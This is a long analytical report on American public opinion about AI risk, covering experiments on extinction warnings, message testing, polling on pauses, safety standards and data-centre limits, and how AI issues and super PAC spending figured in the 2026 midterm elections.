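Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 remained significant. The headlines therefore made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, the headlines also made immediate harms seem more possible.

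The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred (−0.42). That difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study was larger and found no such drop. Its participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

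The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That conclusion is fair for people reading headlines, but critics also make the claim about institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Researchers would have to look at budgets and agendas to find out.

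Another version of the claim is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then crowd out concern for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) objects to the first step, suggesting that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment and that faster development may then have made people worry about extinction.

### Longer warnings

A one-sentence warning has little effect on support for AI. When researchers told Americans that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

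Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger treatment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, and questioned them before and after. Participants came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, and their answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable.

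Views on whether humans would lose control of AI showed no clear change in either direction after participants read a packet about catastrophe. This is surprising, but the choice of questions may partly explain it. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the second set was harder, it could have hidden a real change or created a false one.

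Another 718 people in the experiment read neutral explanations of AI. About half read a version that described software in human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the rest read a version that avoided such language. The wording made no substantial difference to their opinions. This result gives little support to critics who blame fear of AI on careless metaphors, though reading such language every day for years might have an effect that one session doesn't.

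The longest warning was an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then answered objections from a moderator and the audience. Soares also co-wrote the study and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence, so he was helping to test his own advocacy. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

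People who chose to attend a talk about human extinction were not typical, and there was no comparison group. The differences within the audience are more informative. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may have had more to learn or been more willing to go along with the speaker.

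Objections seem to have lowered estimates in the first AI Impacts poll, but they did not lower this audience's estimates. One possible reason is that Soares could answer them, whereas AI Impacts printed its counterarguments without replies.

In a separate experiment, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and assigned each of them one of four texts to read, including an essay by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed the experts' views significantly either. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

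### Jobs, children or extinction?

The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to demand action on AI, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in every set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to national security, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

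This ranking shows which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show whether any of them change minds. Even if all 18 made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could greatly lower its score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

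Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which they expect to make most people dismiss talk of extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants became slightly more convinced that AI could cause such a disaster, although they may still have had no intention of doing anything about it. Concern about jobs, the most popular theme, can also fail to lead to action. People in the foundation's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the danger to politics.

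The choice of messenger also matters. In July and August 2026, the opinion-research firm Engagious played scripts arguing for AI safeguards to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger now seemed real to conservatives too, rather than speculative.

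Engagious credits the incident and may be right, but it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or an account of the incident, and keep the rest of the script the same.

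Scientists may not be ideal messengers about AI risk. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two preregistered experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI meant to benefit society. People might respond differently to a consensus that AI is dangerous.

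### From fear to policy

Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in their second study, but their article concentrates on beliefs. An experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 provides better evidence on policy. Some participants read a 400-word mock news article about AI's dangers, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. Others read about its benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article about dangers lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points, and their support for developing AI by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits made people more positive about AI but did not make them want regulation less.

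Most Americans already wanted AI regulated, which may have left little room for the warning to increase support. The effects may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The warning article combined many dangers, so nobody can tell which of them had the effect.

People can also support a policy without sharing the fear behind it. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious found support for six specific measures, including a kill switch and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not participants worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. At Harvard, the share agreeing that AI extinction risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, rising from 93% before the talk to 96% after it.

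An advocate's pilot study produced much larger numbers. Wilson reports that after about three minutes with material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. But participants were reporting for themselves whether their views had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily say, out of politeness, that it affected them, even if their opinion is the same as before.

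Experiments on other risks show that policy views can shift by very different amounts even when the risks come to feel closer by similar amounts. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which Americans co-wrote a story with an AI system about how a problem would affect their own lives. The problem was a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment, and a cyberattack on satellites in the other. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the two risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but it moved policy views by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellites.

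Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. The same might hold for AI, since Americans' views of it don't divide neatly by party. But the second experiment also used different policy questions, which could account for part of the difference.

### Slower influences

AI Impacts, Hou and colleagues, and the Harvard survey all asked their final questions in the same session as the warning, so their results can't show whether anyone still felt differently a week later. Lasting effects are possible. Researchers who surveyed Americans twice about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the climate found that news-style arguments had a lasting effect on opinion. The same may not be true of AI, because people constantly hear about it from other sources.

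Campaigners are trying to become one of those constant sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on one AI safety group's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. View counts don't show how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

Opinion has moved over longer periods. Since 2020, Research!America has recorded a growing emphasis on AI's risks in every age group. Arguments could have contributed, but so could lost jobs, new data centres or people's own use of chatbots. Palm and colleagues found that people's experience with chatbots was associated with how worried they were. To test whether using AI changes opinions, researchers could question a group of non-users, give a random half of them free access, and question everyone again months later.

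News events sometimes draw attention when arguments don't. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, after reports linking a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. More searches suggest that more people were paying attention, though not necessarily that they had changed their minds. People don't always hear about news events, however. The Hugging Face break-in was public in July 2026, but most of Engagious' participants learned of it from the firm.

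Political leaders may have more influence than either, particularly over policy. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration, summarises research on "elite cues", the signals people take from politicians and the media instead of studying an issue themselves. These cues tend to work best when an issue is complex and people know little about it, as is true of AI for most voters. Leaders could still divide the public over AI, since University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that it was not a polarised issue in the United States.

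*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that support for regulation rose overall. Republicans consistently supported regulation less than Democrats did, but the parties differed less on what they expected AI to do.

Polls can't show whether Donald Trump influenced Republican voters by dismissing the danger of AI in September 2026, but his change of tone that month would be a good basis for an experiment. Researchers could show some Republicans his "hoax" posts and others the later safety accord, then ask both groups how dangerous they think AI is and whether the government should regulate it.

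## Which beliefs go with support for which safety policies?

A warning can make people more worried about AI without changing what they want done about it, and people can want strict rules without being worried. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. A smaller share, 73%, were concerned about a threat to human survival.

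Fear of extinction cannot explain all of the support for the standards. Fourteen percent of respondents did not support them, counting both opponents and people with no opinion, and 25% were not concerned about human survival. Even if all of the 14% were unconcerned, that leaves 11% of respondents, or 44% of the unconcerned, who supported the standards. By the same arithmetic, at least 42% of the people who trusted the leaders of AI companies also wanted independent standards.

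To support such standards, someone only has to think that companies will sometimes miss or ignore problems in their own products and that an outsider would catch some of them. A person worried about bad medical advice from a chatbot can believe this as easily as a person worried about extinction. The question didn't specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them, but it did mention a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked about "guardrails" without mentioning a drawback, 91% called them important.

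### Slowing down or stopping

The same poll offered four positions on the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two positions or didn't answer. Earlier that month, CBS News had similarly concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

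This doesn't necessarily conflict with Politico's September poll, in which 48% preferred a pause. The poll asked people to choose between a pause and building more advanced systems, so it had no option for those who wanted companies to continue more slowly.

People who think schools, employers and courts need more time to adapt have a good reason to support slowing AI development, even if they don't think AI could kill anyone. It is harder to justify stopping development without believing that the next systems might do irreparable damage. Supporters of either policy also have to believe that people would use the extra time well and that China would not take the lead.

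The option to stop had an end point, but respondents may have had very different ideas of when it would come. The halt would be short if evaluating a system means a few weeks of tests, but it could last for decades if it means proving that a superhuman system is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. Even so, most people in the same survey said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life.

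Democrats and Republicans differ more over the pace of AI development than over some of the main goals. In the Associated Press poll, Democrats were much more likely to say AI is developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Politicians might therefore find it easier to agree on safety tests than on a slowdown.

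### Bans and lawsuits

Supporting a ban on superintelligence requires the stronger beliefs that somebody could build it, that nobody could reliably control it, and that a failure might be permanent. People who make the not-yet argument could support or oppose a ban, because banning something impossible would be harmless but pointless.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The figure combines people who would accept superintelligence as soon as it was proven safe and controllable with people who would never accept it. Both groups would support a ban today, but they would disagree about keeping it once a company claimed to have that proof.

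Support for liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes, depends on believing that companies would take more care if mistakes cost them money. At a Newsweek webinar a week after the November 2026 elections, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Persily therefore also suggested testing systems before release and reporting incidents. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted product-liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems first.

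### Jobs and data centres

About 8 in 10 adults in the Associated Press poll of September 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that he mentioned *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI, which a poll that recorded only his main concern would have missed.

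Most people who want workers protected don't seem to fear for their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Support for protecting workers is about three times as high, so much of it must come from concern for other people or for the economy.

People who share the goal of protecting workers may still want very different laws. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, suggested training and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted to having no robust set of answers. A rule on layoffs would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to establish whether a person lost their job because of AI or a fall in sales. Penniman doubted that proposed basic-income payments would be large enough.

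Opposition to data centres is more concrete. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area and 48% strongly opposed it. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the usual complaints: demand for water and electricity, noise, land use, and strain on local grids.

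Some people have less practical objections. Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard focus group members call data centres "soulless" and say that nobody really worked in them. Some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. When they learned that data centres also run GPS and Netflix, they replied that those seemed to be working fine already. Similarly, Mamo thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that was changing faster and slipping out of their control.

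A person who fears superintelligence might vote for the same ban, since developers need data centres to train their models. But a ban in one town does little to reduce that danger if the company can build in the next county, whereas it fully solves the town's noise problem. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of support for AI safety.

### Why a link is not a cause

*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to examine which beliefs go with support for AI policies. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less supportive of restrictions.

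The correlation between trust in government and support for regulation is consistent with many Americans wanting more regulation from a government they don't trust. Trust can make people somewhat more willing to support a rule even if most of its supporters have little trust in government.

Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Americans with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In their own survey, worries about AI were associated with trust in science, gender, and whether people favoured caution or unrestricted innovation. The attitude toward caution seems closest to a policy preference. Palm and colleagues predicted that people who favour caution would be less supportive of AI's development, but someone who wants every new technology tested first may have held that view long before hearing any argument about AI.

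A correlation between fearing extinction and supporting a pause doesn't show that the extinction argument produced the support, partly because distrust of technology companies could lead people to both. Suppose that half of a group of 100 people distrust these companies. Among the distrustful, 80% fear extinction and 80% support a pause, while among the rest both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each half, people who fear extinction are no more likely to support a pause than people who don't. Across the whole group, 68% of those who fear extinction would still support a pause, compared with 32% of those who don't.

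- Fifty people fear extinction, 40 of them distrustful. Of these 50, 34 support a pause (32 distrustful people and 2 others), or 68%.
- Fifty people don't fear extinction, 10 of them distrustful. Of these 50, 16 support a pause (8 distrustful people and 8 others), or 32%.

If distrust leads people both to fear extinction and to support a pause, a survey could find that those who fear extinction are more than twice as likely to support a pause, even if the fear itself has no effect on their support. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are equally distrustful, but only if they measured distrust and every other shared cause.

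Supporting a policy can also lead people to a belief. Someone who wants a pause to protect illustrators' jobs may accept the argument about extinction because it supports a conclusion they have already reached. A voter may also take both the belief and the policy from a politician they like.

Experiments avoid these difficulties and suggest that people's beliefs about AI and their support for policies can change separately. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, for example, reading about AI's benefits made people more hopeful about AI but didn't make them want less regulation. Expecting AI to do good may therefore be a poor predictor of opposition to regulation.

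### One bill, two answers

Polls on California's SB 1047 show how much the wording of a question can matter. The 2024 bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions, and let the state sue developers who didn't. In August, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published polls on it.

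| | Policy institute | Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require companies that develop advanced AI to conduct safety tests | Create a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI models |
| Who would pay | Developers whose models cause a catastrophe after they failed to take precautions | Small start-ups, with fines of up to tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out the orders of "state bureaucrats" |
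| Objections mentioned | None | Companies might leave California and take jobs and investment with them |
| Support | 70% | 28% |
| Oppose | 13% | 46% |

The 42-point gap in support is far too large to be due to chance. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they knew almost nothing about it beyond the description they were given. The institute described only the bill's safety benefits in its question, while the Chamber described only the drawbacks.

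Neither question was balanced, but the Chamber's was also misleading, because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. The institute's description was accurate, but it left out reasonable objections, such as that a developer might not know which precautions a court would accept. It also combined testing with liability, so the 70% doesn't measure support for each separately.

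Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Neither poll measured what Californians would think after hearing a fair account from both sides. The two descriptions might have produced a smaller gap among people who already knew about the bill. A pollster could test this by asking everyone in one sample what they had heard about the bill, then randomly giving each person one of the two questions.

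The same caution applies to the 86% support for independent standards. Support would almost certainly have been lower if Quinnipiac had asked about a new federal agency with the power to fine start-ups. But a drop below half would be surprising, since the actual question already mentioned slower development and only 9% objected.

### Did AI move votes in 2026?

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Two surveys of voters give very different impressions of how much this opposition mattered.

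In Cygnal's post-election survey, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The results probably differ because a voter can have several major factors but only one that matters most. They also cover different subjects, AI and AI data centres, and someone angry that a data centre had raised their electricity bill might reasonably tell a pollster that they voted on the cost of living.

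Other surveys fit the view that AI was a secondary issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in a Gallup survey just before the election. The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence because it misses voters who became concerned about AI because of their bills. "A major factor" probably overstates it, since people readily agree that something they dislike was a factor.

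Voters were much clearer when they voted directly on whether to limit data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 17 full or partial bans, among other restrictions, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The side favouring limits had also won all six earlier local votes.

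These places weren't typical of the country. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, which already has over 200 data centres, and a town is more likely to vote on data centres if its residents are already fighting over one. But Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican votes in the areas that passed restrictions.

Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition had benefited Democratic candidates. That may be right, but Democratic voters could also have become more hostile to data centres because their candidates criticised the projects. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still mainly voted Republican, so for many of them the issue didn't outweigh party loyalty.

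Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that the members of Congress who most favoured AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans defeated by the time it was published, 13 were scored as AI "boosters". But Republicans in general were more favourable to data centres, and the party did badly overall, so the 13 may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. A fairer test would compare the boosters with sceptical Republicans in equally close districts. Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres before the vote, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which is another small reason not to read too much into the results.

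### What the money bought

Companies and investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

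The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race it had spent the most on. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The advertisements against Graham were as much about living costs as about AI. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than the candidates' views on AI.

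Super PACs' success rates can be misleading because much of their money goes to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million and won the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how public hostility had led the AI groups to change tactics before the vote. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than the AI super PACs spent in total.

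Lawmakers have passed several of the milder policies and few of the strong ones. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York then passed a weakened RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties. In Congress, a Republican bill sponsored by Jon Husted of Ohio would have kept households from having to pay for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed. No American government has banned superintelligence or ordered a general pause, though polls have repeatedly found that more people support slowing AI down than oppose it.

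Salience helps explain this. A politician who votes against independent standards goes against 86% of the public, but may lose hardly any votes if few people choose a candidate on that issue. The affected companies follow such votes closely and remember them. A data centre is different because residents can see the building, know who approved it and vote on it directly.

### Should broad but shallow support guide policy?

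Penniman thinks politicians should act on the public's unease now and "go big" instead of regulating one issue at a time, because AI is moving quickly. There is a good democratic case for this, since voters rarely know the details of medicine or aviation law but still expect governments to act on their wish for safe drugs and planes. Support for AI safeguards is also fairly consistent. Majorities in both parties want them, and most people still do when a survey question mentions a cost.

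Mamo is more cautious about turning local votes into national policy. Some places want the investment that data centres bring, and Mamo argues against a national ban. The rival polls on SB 1047 are another reason for caution, since support that drops sharply when a poll describes the bill in hostile terms might also drop during a real campaign. People who have rarely thought about a policy may not have considered what they would give up for it.

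Polls are good evidence that Americans want someone other than the companies to check powerful AI, and politicians who oppose this should have to explain why. But polls are poor evidence about how long a pause should last or which models a law should cover, because almost no respondents have had to think about those questions.

One way to learn what people would want after thinking about AI is to let them study it first. In November 2023, the week of an international AI safety summit in Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public chosen by lottery. After several days of discussion with experts and one another, they called for a global AI body that would include citizens as well as governments and experts, a larger public role in Britain's own decisions about AI, and training to help workers through the change. They were still concerned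 about jobs, and they did not ask for AI to stop.

Eleven people can't represent a country, and organisers can influence a panel through the experts they invite. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveys more people in less depth. It gives registered voters a short briefing and the best arguments for and against a proposal, then asks them to decide. In 2024 about 8 in 10 respondents, including large majorities of both parties, supported making AI programs pass a test before companies could use them for decisions that affect people's lives. Most voters therefore still supported testing after a fair hearing of the objections, which neither poll on SB 1047 had given.
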